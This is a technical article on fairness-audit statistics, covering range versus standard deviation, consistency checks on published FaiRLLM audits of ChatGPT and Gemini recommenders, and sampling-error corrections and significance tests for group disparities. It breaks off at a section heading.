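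Another of their entries fails because the standard deviation is too small. For Gemini's music recommendations by body type, the table gives a highest similarity of 0.7063, a lowest of 0.6097, and a range of 0.0966. Half the range is 0.0483, but the standard deviation is given as 0.0078. A typing error seems likely, because if two digits were swapped and the lowest similarity was really 0.6907, the range would be 0.0156 and half of it would be exactly 0.0078. The printed range makes the disparity by body type larger than the one by race (0.0797), while the corrected range would make it the smallest of the eight attributes.

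A table can pass the check and still be wrong. For Gemini's film recommendations, Sah and colleagues report ranges and standard deviations for eight attributes under two ranking-based similarity measures. All 32 figures are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for ChatGPT's music recommendations. They pass because the original figures were consistent with each other, but two different models and tasks are very unlikely to give the same results to four decimal places.

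A failure can also mean that a paper defines the measures differently. *Reproducing FACTER* (2026) re-examined a method for making language-model recommenders fairer and found that its code used the names SNSR and SNSV for the largest and the average distance between pairs of groups. Two groups form only one pair, so the two figures would be equal, instead of one being half the other.

With two or three groups, the ratio of the standard deviation to the range R also shows whether an auditor divided by K or K−1. For three groups, the standard deviation is at least 0.5R with K−1 and at most 0.471R with K. The upper limit with K−1 is 0.577R, and Petocz (2005), in *The upper bound on standard deviation as a function of range*, notes that it is the same for four groups as for three. From four groups onwards, the possible ratios for the two divisors overlap, so the ratio no longer always identifies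 the divisor.

If a table doesn't list its groups, the lower limit on the variance still gives a minimum for their number, which is R² divided by twice the variance. In Zhang and colleagues' music results, one range across countries is 0.0475 and the standard deviation is 0.0141, so there must be at least six countries.

Knowing the average of the group values makes the check much stricter. Ellis (2025), in *The maximum variance of a finite dataset*, starts from an earlier result by Bhatia and Davis, that the variance is at most (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum), and works out the exact maximum for a given number of values. Sharma gives a matching improvement to the lower limit, which rises as the mean moves away from the midpoint between the extremes:

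$$\text{variance} \;\ge\; \frac{R^2}{2K} + \frac{2}{K-2}\left(\bar{y}-\frac{\max_k y_k+\min_k y_k}{2}\right)^2$$

If the highest accuracy among 40 groups is 90% and the lowest is 70%, the standard deviation could be anything from 2.2 to 10 points. If the average is also known to be 89.5%, one group must have 70% accuracy and the other 39 must have 90%. Both of the stricter limits on the variance are then 9.75, so the standard deviation is 3.12 points.

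### Attributes with different numbers of groups

The range and the standard deviation can disagree more easily when an auditor compares attributes instead of models, because the number of groups affects each measure differently.

Adding a group can never reduce the range, but it often reduces the standard deviation. If model B had a sixth group with 88% accuracy, its range would stay at 10 and its variance would fall from 20 to 16.7. In general, if K groups have variance V and a new group is at distance d from their mean, the formula that Sharma uses for combining two sets of values gives:

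$$\text{new variance} = \frac{K}{K+1}V + \frac{K}{(K+1)^2}d^2$$

The variance therefore falls whenever d is less than √((K+1)/K) standard deviations, which is about 1.1 for five groups.

This dilution can make the two measures rank attributes in opposite orders. Suppose a speech system is 90% accurate for one gender and 80% for the other, so the standard deviation is 5 points. Across 40 languages, it is 95% accurate for one, 55% for another and 75% for each of the rest, so the standard deviation is 4.47 points. Gender appears to be the larger problem by standard deviation, but language appears to be the larger problem by range, which is 40 points for language and 10 for gender.

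The number of groups in the attribute with the larger range mostly determines how far apart the two ranges can be in a reversal. If that attribute has only two groups, a reversal is impossible, because its standard deviation is half its range and the standard deviation of an attribute with a smaller range can't be that large. The spam-classifier example from Lum and colleagues has 15 age groups and 40 languages. The range across languages could be up to 4.46 times the range across age groups and the standard deviation across languages could still be smaller. If age had the larger range, a reversal would be possible only if that range were at most 2.74 times the range across languages.

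The two measures disagree in Zhang and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT's film recommendations. The overlap between lists of recommended films has a larger range across countries than across four racial groups (0.193 against 0.166), but a slightly smaller standard deviation (0.060 against 0.062). Part of the disagreement may arise because there are more countries than racial groups, so we cannot tell from these figures alone whether the recommendations depend more on a user's country or race.

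## What happened when language-model recommenders were audited with both measures?

The film figures for country and race come from an audit by Zhang and colleagues that several later studies have copied. It examined a language-model recommender, a system in which users describe their tastes in ordinary language and the model replies with a list of titles. The researchers built a benchmark called FaiRLLM to test whether ChatGPT's lists depend on who the user claims to be.

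### How FaiRLLM measures each group

The benchmark starts with a neutral prompt in which the user says they are a fan of a singer or film director and asks for 20 song or film titles. Zhang and colleagues wrote one such prompt for each of 500 singers and 500 directors, choosing famous names that ChatGPT was likely to know. They inserted a description of the user, so that "a fan" became "a female fan" or "an African fan", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The descriptions covered eight attributes: age, country, gender, continent, occupation, race, religion and body type (labeled "physics" in their table). They set ChatGPT's sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers.

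For each description, Zhang and colleagues compared every new list with the neutral list for the same singer or director. The group value is the average similarity over all 500.

Their simplest similarity score is the Jaccard score, which divides the number of titles that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{\text{titles in both lists}}{\text{titles in either list}}$$

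If two lists of 20 share 12 titles, they contain 28 different titles in total, so the score is 12/28, or 0.43. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Each additional shared title raises the score by more than the one before. Going from 10 shared titles to 11 adds 0.05, while going from 18 to 19 adds 0.09, so a gap of one title between groups looks bigger when their lists are close to the neutral one.

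The other two scores also depend on the order of the titles. SERP* weights each shared title by its place in the new list, from 20 for the first to 1 for the last, and divides the total by the highest possible sum, 210. PRAG* is the share of the 190 pairs of titles in the new list that the neutral list puts in the same order. A title missing from the neutral list counts as last.

The published SERP* scores do not fit this formula. Two lists that share 18 of 20 titles have a Jaccard score of 0.82 and a SERP* score of at least 0.81, yet in the music table, Jaccard scores of up to 0.80 appear beside SERP* scores of about 0.25. The published SERP* scores seem to be on a smaller scale than the formula implies. If they are all too small by the same factor, the range and the standard deviation shrink by that factor too, so the order of the attributes stays the same.

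For each attribute, Zhang and colleagues then calculate SNSR (Sensitive-to-Neutral Similarity Range), which is the range of the group values, and SNSV (Sensitive-to-Neutral Similarity Variance), which is their standard deviation:

$$\text{SNSR} = \max_{a}\overline{\text{Sim}}(a) - \min_{a}\overline{\text{Sim}}(a)$$

$$\text{SNSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a}\left(\overline{\text{Sim}}(a) - \text{mean}\right)^2}$$

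Here, $\overline{\text{Sim}}(a)$ is the average similarity for description a, and K is the number of descriptions within the attribute. Zhang and colleagues interpret a higher value on either measure as greater unfairness.

### Results for ChatGPT

The table gives the results for the Jaccard score, with the attributes in order of their range for films.

| Attribute | Films: lowest and highest similarity | Films: SNSR | Films: SNSV | Music: SNSR | Music: SNSV |
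|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.3803 to 0.5733 | 0.1931 | 0.0604 | 0.0475 | 0.0141 |
| Race | 0.3250 to 0.4908 | 0.1658 | 0.0619 | 0.0173 | 0.0065 |
| Continent | 0.4342 to 0.5733 | 0.1391 | 0.0572 | 0.0487 | 0.0203 |
| Gender | 0.4586 to 0.5451 | 0.0865 | 0.0351 | 0.0177 | 0.0067 |
| Religion | 0.3405 to 0.4057 | 0.0651 | 0.0307 | 0.0554 | 0.0248 |
| Occupation | 0.4594 to 0.5115 | 0.0521 | 0.0229 | 0.0410 | 0.0143 |
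| Age | 0.5123 to 0.5410 | 0.0288 | 0.0122 | 0.0139 | 0.0057 |
| Body type | 0.5327 to 0.5401 | 0.0075 | 0.0037 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |

ChatGPT's film lists changed a good deal when the prompt mentioned race. A Jaccard score of 0.325 means that two 20-title lists share about 10 titles, and a score of 0.491 means that they share about 13. Most attributes affected the music lists less than the film lists, and the lowest music score was 0.65, for one of the religions.

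In the table, range and standard deviation rank two pairs of attributes in opposite orders. The first pair is country and race for films. The second is country and occupation for music, where country has a larger range (0.0475 against 0.0410) but a slightly smaller standard deviation (0.0141 against 0.0143). The difference in standard deviation is so small that a different set of singers might have removed it.

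In the full results, range and standard deviation rarely disagree about which of two attributes has the larger disparity. The eight attributes form 28 pairs, each compared on three similarity scores for two kinds of recommendation, and the measures disagree in six of the 168 comparisons. All six involve country, which has the larger range but the smaller standard deviation each time, as expected for an attribute with many groups.

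The standard deviation is half the range for body type but not for gender, because Zhang and colleagues used more than two descriptions for gender.

The highest similarity scores for country and continent are identical to four decimal places in five of the six sets of results, presumably because "American" is included in both categories and produces the same prompt. For films, country has the larger range only because at least one country scored lower than every continent.

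Zhang and colleagues rank the attributes by SNSV, using the PRAG* score, and plot the four highest as the most unfair. These are religion, continent, occupation and country for music, and race, country, continent and religion for films. Ranking by SNSR instead would swap occupation and country for music and change nothing for films. With SERP*, however, the top four for music depend on the measure. Country ranks third by SNSR but fifth by SNSV, so occupation replaces it in the top four when ranking by SNSV.

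The choice of similarity score matters more than the choice between the two measures. For music, switching from the range to the standard deviation under the Jaccard score changes the order of one of the 28 pairs of attributes. Switching from Jaccard to SERP* while keeping the standard deviation changes the order of six pairs and moves race from sixth place to second.

Zhang and colleagues also used continent to test whether the differences depended on exact wording. Lists for a user described as "Afrian" or "Africcan" were further from the neutral list, like those for "African". With Chinese prompts, lists for African and Asian users were still less similar to the neutral list than lists for American users were. The pattern for continent therefore does not come from one English phrase, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the same tests on the other seven attributes.

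### What similarity to a neutral list means

Zhang and colleagues call the group with the highest similarity the most advantaged. They reason that many users prefer not to reveal their race or religion, so they get the neutral list. If that list closely resembles the list for American users but not the list for African users, ChatGPT's default answer suits Americans better.

This argument assumes that the list for "an African fan" is closer to what African users want. ChatGPT might instead be relying on a stereotype, in which case African users would get a worse list than the neutral one if they mentioned where they are from. The similarity score would be the same in both cases, so a low score shows that the description changed the list, but not whether the change helped.

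The two measures also don't reflect how much the lists differ overall from the neutral list. For films, every religion has a lower similarity score than every gender, so mentioning a religion changes more of the list. Yet the range and standard deviation are larger for gender, because the religions all change the list by similar amounts. If mentioning any religion replaced all 20 titles, both measures would be zero and the recommender would appear perfectly fair across religions.

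Two groups' lists can even be equally similar to the neutral list and share no titles with each other. Suppose women get the first ten of the neutral list's 20 titles plus ten new ones, and men get the last ten plus ten different new ones. Each list shares ten titles with the neutral list, so both score 0.33, and the range and standard deviation are zero. An auditor can detect the difference only by comparing the groups' lists directly.

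### Separating unfairness from personalisation

In *CFaiRLLM*, Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024) object that FaiRLLM treats any difference from the neutral list as possible bias, when some differences may be legitimate personalisation. A recommender that learns a user's age might suggest films the user actually prefers. To test for this, the auditor needs to know what each user likes, and can't learn that from FaiRLLM's invented fans.

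Deldjoo and Di Noia used real viewing and listening histories from 150 users in MovieLens, a film dataset, and 150 in LastFM, a music dataset. They split each history by date, using ten items from the earlier part to describe the user's tastes in the prompt and the later part to see what the user went on to choose. The prompts asked for ten recommendations and mentioned the user's sex, age group, both or neither.

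To fix this, they remove every title that does not appear in the later part of the user's history, from both the neutral list and the list for the described user. They then calculate similarity, SNSR and SNSV on the remaining titles. If the two lists differ only in titles the user never chose, the difference no longer counts.

Their results without this filter include a real case of groups equally far from neutral. When the ten films in the prompt were the user's top-rated ones, the Jaccard score was 0.676 for men and 0.613 for women, a range of 0.0635. When the ten films were chosen at random, the scores were 0.168 and 0.167, a range of 0.0010. By both summary measures, random selection looks more than 60 times fairer. But it produced lists that shared only about three of ten titles with the neutral list, compared with about eight for top-rated films, so the recommendations were far less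 stable for both groups.

Deldjoo and Di Noia conclude that the recommenders look fairer once true preferences are taken into account. With top-rated films, for example, the filter reduces the range across three age groups from 0.0793 to 0.0437 and the standard deviation from 0.0370 to 0.0179. However, it also reduces the average similarity from 0.63 to 0.07, because few of the recommended films appear in the later part of the user's history. When all the scores are close to zero, they can't differ by much, but relative to the average, the range grows about fivefold, from 13% to 63%.

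The filter can also increase the range. With randomly selected films, it raises the range between men and women from 0.0010 in the full lists to 0.0210. The filtered similarity is 0.0313 for men, about three times the 0.0103 for women.

The same results include a case where the ranges are equal but the standard deviations differ. Deldjoo and Di Noia calculated filtered PRAG* scores for each age group from prompts that mentioned both sex and age, using either randomly selected or recently watched films.

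| Films in the prompt | Teenagers | Young users | Adults | SNSR | SNSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0370 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0370 | 0.0175 |
| Recent | 0.0370 | 0.0000 | 0.0250 | 0.0370 | 0.0154 |

Only the adults' score differs, and it stays within the limits set by the other two, so the range does not change. The standard deviation falls because the adults' score is no longer at the bottom. The example illustrates the arithmetic, but it is poor evidence about the recommender because the scores fit groups of 27 teenagers and 40 adults, where each non-zero score could come from a single user.

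Another weakness is that the filtered score is still higher when the two lists are more alike. Suppose the neutral list contains two films that the user went on to watch, and the list that takes her age into account contains those two and three more that she watched. The second list is better for her, but the Jaccard score is only 2/5, or 0.4. If the age groups gained by different amounts, SNSR and SNSV would reflect the difference but would not show that every group had benefited.

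Deldjoo and Nazary (2024), in *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness*, address this problem by measuring benefit instead of similarity. They score how well each list matches the user's known preferences, then subtract the neutral list's score from that of the list that uses the attribute. A positive figure means mentioning the attribute helped. In their illustration, men gain 0.12 and women lose 0.15, a difference of 0.27 in men's favour. They keep the sign to show which group benefits more, and use a significance test to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

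They compare only two groups at a time, so they do not have to choose between a range and a standard deviation. An auditor with more groups could apply either measure to the gains and losses. The result would be easier to interpret than SNSR or SNSV, because each group's value would show whether that group was better or worse off. But the approach needs data on what users like, which is also imperfect because people's histories partly reflect what earlier recommenders showed them.

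### Later audits with the same two measures

Later studies have kept the names SNSR and SNSV, but not always the definitions. *PerFairX* (Sah, 2025), which tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek with prompts that described the user's personality, defined SNSV as the variance, without the square root. That definition would change ChatGPT's figure for films by race from 0.0619 to 0.0038. The results tables in *PerFairX* give no figures for either measure, so the change affects no published comparison, but a reader comparing values from the two definitions could easily mistake the change of formula for an improvement in fairness.

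In July 2026, Sah, Lian and colleagues published a larger audit, *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, which applied FaiRLLM's method to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used 1,000 singers and 1,000 directors, twice as many as Zhang and colleagues, and asked for 25 titles instead of 20. Half of the directors were popular, and the researchers picked the other half for diversity. They also repeated the tests with misspelt descriptions and with French prompts, and report that lists for African and Asian users remained further from the neutral list than lists for American users.

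The study adds a score for prompts that describe the user's personality. It equals one minus the mean absolute deviation of the similarities across those prompts, so a higher score means the lists vary less across personalities.

The abstract gives an SNSR of 0.1363 and an SNSV of 0.0507 as its main evidence of unfairness. These are the Jaccard figures for music by continent. The figures for religion in the same row of the table are much larger, at 0.3479 and 0.1420.

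### Checking the Gemini figures

The study lists three continent descriptions: Asian, African and American. For three groups with a range of 0.1363, the lowest possible standard deviation is 0.0556, so the reported 0.0507 is too low for the formula that Sah and colleagues print. Dividing by K−1 would make the mismatch larger, because it raises the minimum to 0.068.

The discrepancy may come from an incomplete list, since the study refers to 31 descriptions but lists only 30. If the missing one was a fourth continent, the minimum would fall to 0.0482 and the headline pair would be possible. So would the other continent figures that fail the check for three groups, which are the Jaccard figures for films and the SERP* and PRAG* figures for music.

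Other attributes have problems that a fourth continent would not explain. With the two genders listed, for example, a range of 0.0387 for music under the Jaccard score should give a standard deviation of about 0.0194, but the reported value is 0.0121. Excluding the personality score and two film rows that match FaiRLLM's figures, the table has 32 pairs of ranges and standard deviations, and 15 of them are outside the limits for the listed number of groups. These include the impossible pair for age and the likely typing error for body type that also appeared in *FairEval*, the 2025 audit from the same research group.

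Some of the failures seem to come from swapped column headings. In the Jaccard row for films, the age figures are 0.0333 and 0.0166, which is what two groups would produce, but the list has three age groups. The body type figures are 0.0405 and 0.0174, which could come from three groups but not from the two listed. Swapping the two headings would fix both mismatches. Each group's similarity score would show whether the headings were swapped.

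The SERP* and PRAG* rows for films repeat ChatGPT's music figures, as in *FairEval*, so they are not evidence about Gemini's film recommendations. A plausible cause is that someone used the older table as a template and did not replace every row. The study's text also lists race, country, continent and religion as the worst attributes for films, which is Zhang and colleagues' ranking for ChatGPT. In the study's own Jaccard row for films, religion, continent and occupation come first.

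The music figures for country and occupation do pass the check, and they show the same reversal as ChatGPT's. Country has the larger range under all three similarity scores, and occupation has the larger standard deviation.

| Similarity score | SNSR, country | SNSR, occupation | SNSV, country | SNSV, occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.1030 | 0.1026 | 0.0326 | 0.0425 |
| SERP* | 0.0348 | 0.0329 | 0.0115 | 0.0142 |
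| PRAG* | 0.1114 | 0.1077 | 0.0356 | 0.0448 |

The ranges for the two attributes are within 6% of each other, but the standard deviation is 23% to 30% higher for occupation. An auditor would therefore rate the two attributes about equally unfair using SNSR alone, but would rate occupation as more unfair using SNSV alone. Part of that difference may come from the number of groups, since the study lists seven nationalities and five occupations. Because there are errors elsewhere in the table, it also supports the ChatGPT result less strongly than a clean replication would.

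## How do small groups and large numbers of groups distort the two measures?

Every measured group value contains some sampling error, and the range and the variance both include these chance differences in the measured disparity. The distortion is worst when groups are small, and for the range it also grows with the number of groups.

### Disparity from chance alone

Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate for every group, and an auditor tests it on 5,000 people split equally among the groups. If each group has n people, the standard error of its accuracy, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is:

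$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

The standard error is 1.26 points for five groups of 1,000 people and 5.66 points for 100 groups of 50. The expected range across K groups is the standard error times the expected range of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 2.326 for five draws and 5.015 for 100. The auditor should therefore expect a range of about 3 points with five groups and about 28 with 100, even though the model has no disparity.

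| Number of groups | People per group | Standard error | Expected variance (K−1) | Expected range | Expected range if every group had 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.79 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 17.4 |
| 40 | 125 | 3.58 | 12.8 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 5.66 | 32.0 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

Splitting the same people into more groups makes each group's accuracy less certain and creates more chances for one group to score unusually high and another unusually low. The last column isolates the second effect by keeping every group at 50 people, and the expected range still more than doubles between five groups and 100. At that group size, the expected variance would be 32 in every row when dividing by K−1, because variance averages over all the groups instead of using only the extremes. Dividing by K would give 25.6 with five groups and 31.7 with 100.

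Comparing the range across attributes with different numbers of groups can mislead an auditor. If an auditor split 5,000 people equally into the 15 age groups and then the 40 languages of the spam-classifier example, and the model were 80% accurate for every group, the expected range would be 7.6 points by age and 15.5 by language. Lum and colleagues simulated six summary measures with 5,000 people split into five to 150 equal groups. Every measure overstated the true disparity, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups.

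Chance raises the measured range on average, though a single audit can still produce a range that is too small. The measured accuracy of the group with the highest true accuracy is correct on average, and the highest measured accuracy in the audit is at least as high as that group's. So on average, the highest measured accuracy is at least as high as the highest true accuracy. By the same reasoning, the lowest measured accuracy is on average no higher than the lowest true accuracy.

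### What sampling error adds to the variance

For the variance, Lum and colleagues give the exact size of the distortion. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error for group k, and the variance divides by K−1, then:

$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

The proof uses the fact that the square of a noisy value is, on average, its true value squared plus its squared standard error. The sum of squared distances from the mean equals the sum of the squared group values minus K times the squared mean. On average, sampling error adds the sum of all the $\sigma_k^2$ to the first term and 1/K of that sum to the second. The net addition is (K−1)/K of the sum, and dividing by K−1 gives the average $\sigma_k^2$.

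The formula shows that small groups can cause most of the inflation in measured variance. Suppose the company choosing between models A and B tests them on 1,000 people, in proportion to each group's share of users, so the two smallest groups have 50 people each. Model A's true variance is 18 (dividing by K−1), but its expected measured variance is 31.5. Those two groups account for three-quarters of the increase, though they make up only a tenth of the users. For model B, the true variance is 25 and the expected measured variance is 39.3.

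Model A still has the lower variance on average, because the same test set adds nearly the same amount to both models' variances. The amount added can differ more between attributes, because each attribute divides the people into groups of different sizes, so a comparison between attributes may rank them wrongly.

### The corrected estimator

Because the distortion is a known quantity, an auditor can estimate it and subtract it:

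$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{measured variance} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{Y_k(1-Y_k)}{n_k}$$

Here $Y_k$ is the model's measured accuracy on group k, as a proportion, and $n_k$ is the number of people in the group. Lum and colleagues trace the method to the statistician William Cochran in 1954 and to Hedges and Olkin, who popularized it in 1985 for measuring how much the results of different studies vary. If the result is negative, researchers usually report zero.

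In simulations with 100 groups, the corrected variance was right on average, whether or not the groups were equal in size or equally well served by the model. But the subtraction removes only the average distortion, so the corrected variance from any one audit can still be too high or too low.

The correction also makes no adjustment for a group in which the model is right for everyone or wrong for everyone, because the estimated error $Y_k(1-Y_k)/n_k$ is then zero. This is always true of a group of one person, so the correction treats the least certain group values as exact. In the income data that Lum and colleagues used, many of the groups formed by combining race and age contain only one person.

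### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

A corrected figure still needs an interval to show how uncertain it is. A common method is the bootstrap. The auditor draws a new sample, with replacement, from each group's existing data and recalculates the measure. After hundreds of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

For the variance, this interval can exclude the true value, because the original data already contain sampling error and each new draw adds more. With the 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80%, the original sampling error adds 32 to the measured variance and the redrawing adds about 31. The recalculated variances therefore average about 63 when the true variance is zero. Applying the correction above to each new sample removes only about half of that 63.

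Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds. If $Y_k^*$ is a group's accuracy in a new sample, their "double-corrected" estimator replaces the term for each group with:

$$\left(2-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k}$$

They tested the three versions in four situations, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each. Every dataset had 5,000 people in 100 groups, with either 50 people in each group or between 10 and 90. True accuracy was either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90% across the groups. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

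| Group sizes | True accuracy | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model had no disparity, the intervals from the first two methods never included zero, so an auditor using either method would have reported a disparity every time. The double-corrected intervals included the true value more than 95% of the time in these rows because a variance cannot be below zero, so an interval can only miss by being too high.

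Bootstrap intervals for the range have the same problem, because each resample adds further sampling error to every group. This may explain why some intervals in published audits are lopsided. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports a gap in error rates by race of 0.076 for a model trained on diabetes data, with a 95% interval from 0.044 to 0.282. The interval extends about six times as far above the estimate as below it.

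### A disparity that may not exist

Lum and colleagues applied the method to the Adult dataset, which has 1994 census records for 48,842 people. They trained a classifier on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was 87.3% accurate on the rest. Group sizes in this test set were very uneven. White people made up 86% of it, and people the dataset labels American Indian and Eskimo made up 0.9%. The oldest of the eight age groups made up 0.1%.

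For the true positive rate, the uncorrected disparity intervals excluded zero for both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included it. Small groups affect this metric most because it uses only the people who actually earned more than $50,000. The corrected results are consistent with no disparity, but they do not show that the classifier treats the groups equally.

### Why the range is harder to correct

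The slides on this work in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) list a correction for the range as future work. Such a correction is difficult because the distortion depends on the true group values. If one group is far ahead and another far behind, those two almost always supply the highest and lowest values, and their errors average out. If all the groups are equal, the gap between the highest and lowest values comes entirely from chance. An auditor would therefore need to know the true disparity to work out how much to subtract.

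One alternative is to adjust the group values before calculating the range. *MESD* (2026), which compares how stable the explanations of a model's predictions are across groups, pulls each group's value towards the overall average:

$$\text{adjusted value} = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,(\text{group value}) + \frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}\,(\text{overall average})$$

Each group's adjusted accuracy is a weighted average of its measured accuracy and the overall average, with the group's size and a constant λ, chosen by the auditor, as the respective weights. Suppose λ is 50 and the overall average is 80%. A group of 10 people with a measured accuracy of 60% moves to 76.7%, while a group of 1,000 with the same measured accuracy moves only to 61%. This adjustment prevents small groups from dominating the range by chance, but it also hides low accuracy in a small group when the problem is real.

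The method can also overcorrect the variance. Suppose sampling error doubles the measured variance. The best estimate for each group separately is then halfway between its measured value and the average. If the auditor moves every group there, the distances from the average are halved and the measured variance is divided by four, so the result is half the true variance.

Better data on small groups would avoid this trade-off. *SureMap* (2024) studies cases where several organizations buy the same model and each tests it on its own users. Pooling information across the organizations improves the estimates for groups that are small in any one test set.

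### Testing whether a range is larger than chance

An auditor can also leave the range uncorrected and ask how often chance would produce one as large. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling the group labels among the people in the test set and recalculating the range each time. The shuffled groups have the same number and sizes as the real ones, so their ranges are inflated by the same amount. If only 1% of the shuffled ranges are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

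*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) audited simulated medical data covering 16 diseases and 15 attributes. It measured disparity as the larger of two ranges, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates. The test shuffled each attribute's labels 5,000 times, only among patients with the same outcome, so that real differences in how common a disease was did not affect the result. Testing all 240 combinations of disease and attribute at a 5% threshold would produce about 12 false alarms if there were no disparities, so the paper used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results.

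The size of a range was a poor guide to whether it was significant. Race had an average range of 0.274 and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases, while food security had a smaller average range, 0.185, but was significant for all 16. Race had five groups, the smallest of which had about nine patients with the disease, while food security had two groups, each with at least 123 such patients.

To account for this, Roy and colleagues calculated the smallest gap that the test could be expected to detect 80% of the time for each attribute. They assumed a rate of 30% and used the number of positive cases in the smallest group, $n^+$:

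$$\text{smallest detectable gap} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{n^+}}$$

For age, with 30 positive cases in the smallest group, the smallest detectable gap is 0.33. The measured range was 0.113 and was not significant for any disease. As Roy and colleagues point out, this does not show that the model treats age groups equally, because the test could easily miss a gap three times as large. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest detectable gap is 1.02, which is larger than any possible gap between two rates. Roy and colleagues did not test these combinations, even though the average range, 0.703, was the highest in the audit.

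This standard is too strict, partly because the formula treats both groups as if they were the size of the smaller one. By this standard, 12 of the 15 attributes had ranges too small to detect reliably. One of them was disability, with an average range of 0.095 and a detectable gap of 0.17, but the differences between disability groups were significant for all 16 diseases.

Their general guidance on sample size is also hard to use. One table gives a 73% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 with 8,000 people per group, but lists the smallest detectable gap at that size as 0.016. The two figures cannot rest on the same assumptions. By the formula above, detecting a gap of 0.05 requires about 1,300 positive cases in each group.

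### Finding which groups differ

A significant range shows that some groups differ, but not which ones beyond the two extremes. Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, developed a method for finding which groups differ in face recognition. It compares their false non-match rates, which measure how often a system fails to recognize that two photographs show the same person. The method repeatedly resamples the people in the test set and records the largest change in any group's rate each time. A high percentile of these changes sets a margin of error around the overall rate, and any group whose rate falls outside the margin counts as different. The method resamples people instead of photographs because errors on the same person's photographs tend to occur together.

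The margin has to grow with the number of groups. In simulations with 400 people, 10 attempts each and an error rate of 2.5%, the 95th-percentile margin was 1.77 points for three groups and 3.03 points for six. Doubling the number of groups halves the size of each, which alone would raise the margin by about 41%, to 2.5 points. Most of the remaining increase comes from taking the largest change among six groups instead of three.

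Schuckers and colleagues then tested a face-recognition model on police photographs of 13,160 people. The overall error rate was 2.96%, and the margin was 0.94 percentage points. The rates for white people (5.30%) and women (5.66%) fell outside that margin, while the rates for Black people, men and three age groups fell within it.

Cherian and Candès (2023) explain in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that a single margin for all groups is too wide for large groups, because the smallest groups have the largest errors and so set the margin. Their method gives each group a bound that depends on its size, and the bounds hold for all groups at once. A second, less strict method flags groups while controlling the expected share of false flags. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups by race, gender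 and age. It flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five points above average, with at most 10% of the flags expected to be wrong. They accept some false flags because they think it is worse to wrongly certify a model as fair.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) has since developed other tests for the same two tasks, certifying a model and flagging groups.

### How many people a test needs

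Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, worked out how much data an auditor needs to detect a large gap when there is a very large number of groups. They define the largest gap as the greatest distance of any group from the average, instead of the range, which is between one and two times as large.

Any test that distinguishes a model with no gaps from one with a gap of at least ε needs a number of people proportional to the number of groups divided by ε². The gap may affect only one group, and the auditor does not know which, so the sample needs enough people from every group to reveal it. With 50,000 people and more than about 200,000 equally common groups, any test for a 10-point gap has an error rate of at least 45%, which is barely better than guessing. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes produce 262,144 groups.

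Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose testing a less demanding measure from finance, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). It is the average gap among the worst-affected groups, and the auditor chooses what share of groups to include. Including every group gives the average gap, and including only one gives the largest gap.

The test estimates the variance across groups. If the worst 10% of groups have an average gap of ε, that variance must be at least 0.1 × ε², so a variance well below that rules out such a gap. With many groups, and for a fixed share of worst groups and a fixed gap, the number of people needed grows only with the square root of the number of groups.

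The estimate also avoids most of the inflation described above. The square of a group's measured rate is too high on average, so the test instead multiplies the results of two different people from the same group. The need for such pairs also explains the square root. Among n people spread evenly over K groups, about n²/(2K) pairs belong to the same group, so these pairs start to appear once n is around the square root of K. An auditor who can choose whom to test does even better by picking groups at random and testing two people from each, because the number of people needed then doesn't depend on the number of groups.

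In a simulation with 1,024 groups, the CVaR test clearly separated fair from unfair models with 300 people, while a test of the largest gap did poorly even with 1,500. But the simulation suited CVaR, because a fifth of the groups had a rate of 5% and the rest had 50%. If only one of the 1,024 groups had the low rate, the average gap among the worst 10% would be about half a point, and the test would almost certainly miss it. CVaR can therefore dilute a serious problem in one group, as the variance does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the method may overlook rare groups.

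### Repeated answers from language models

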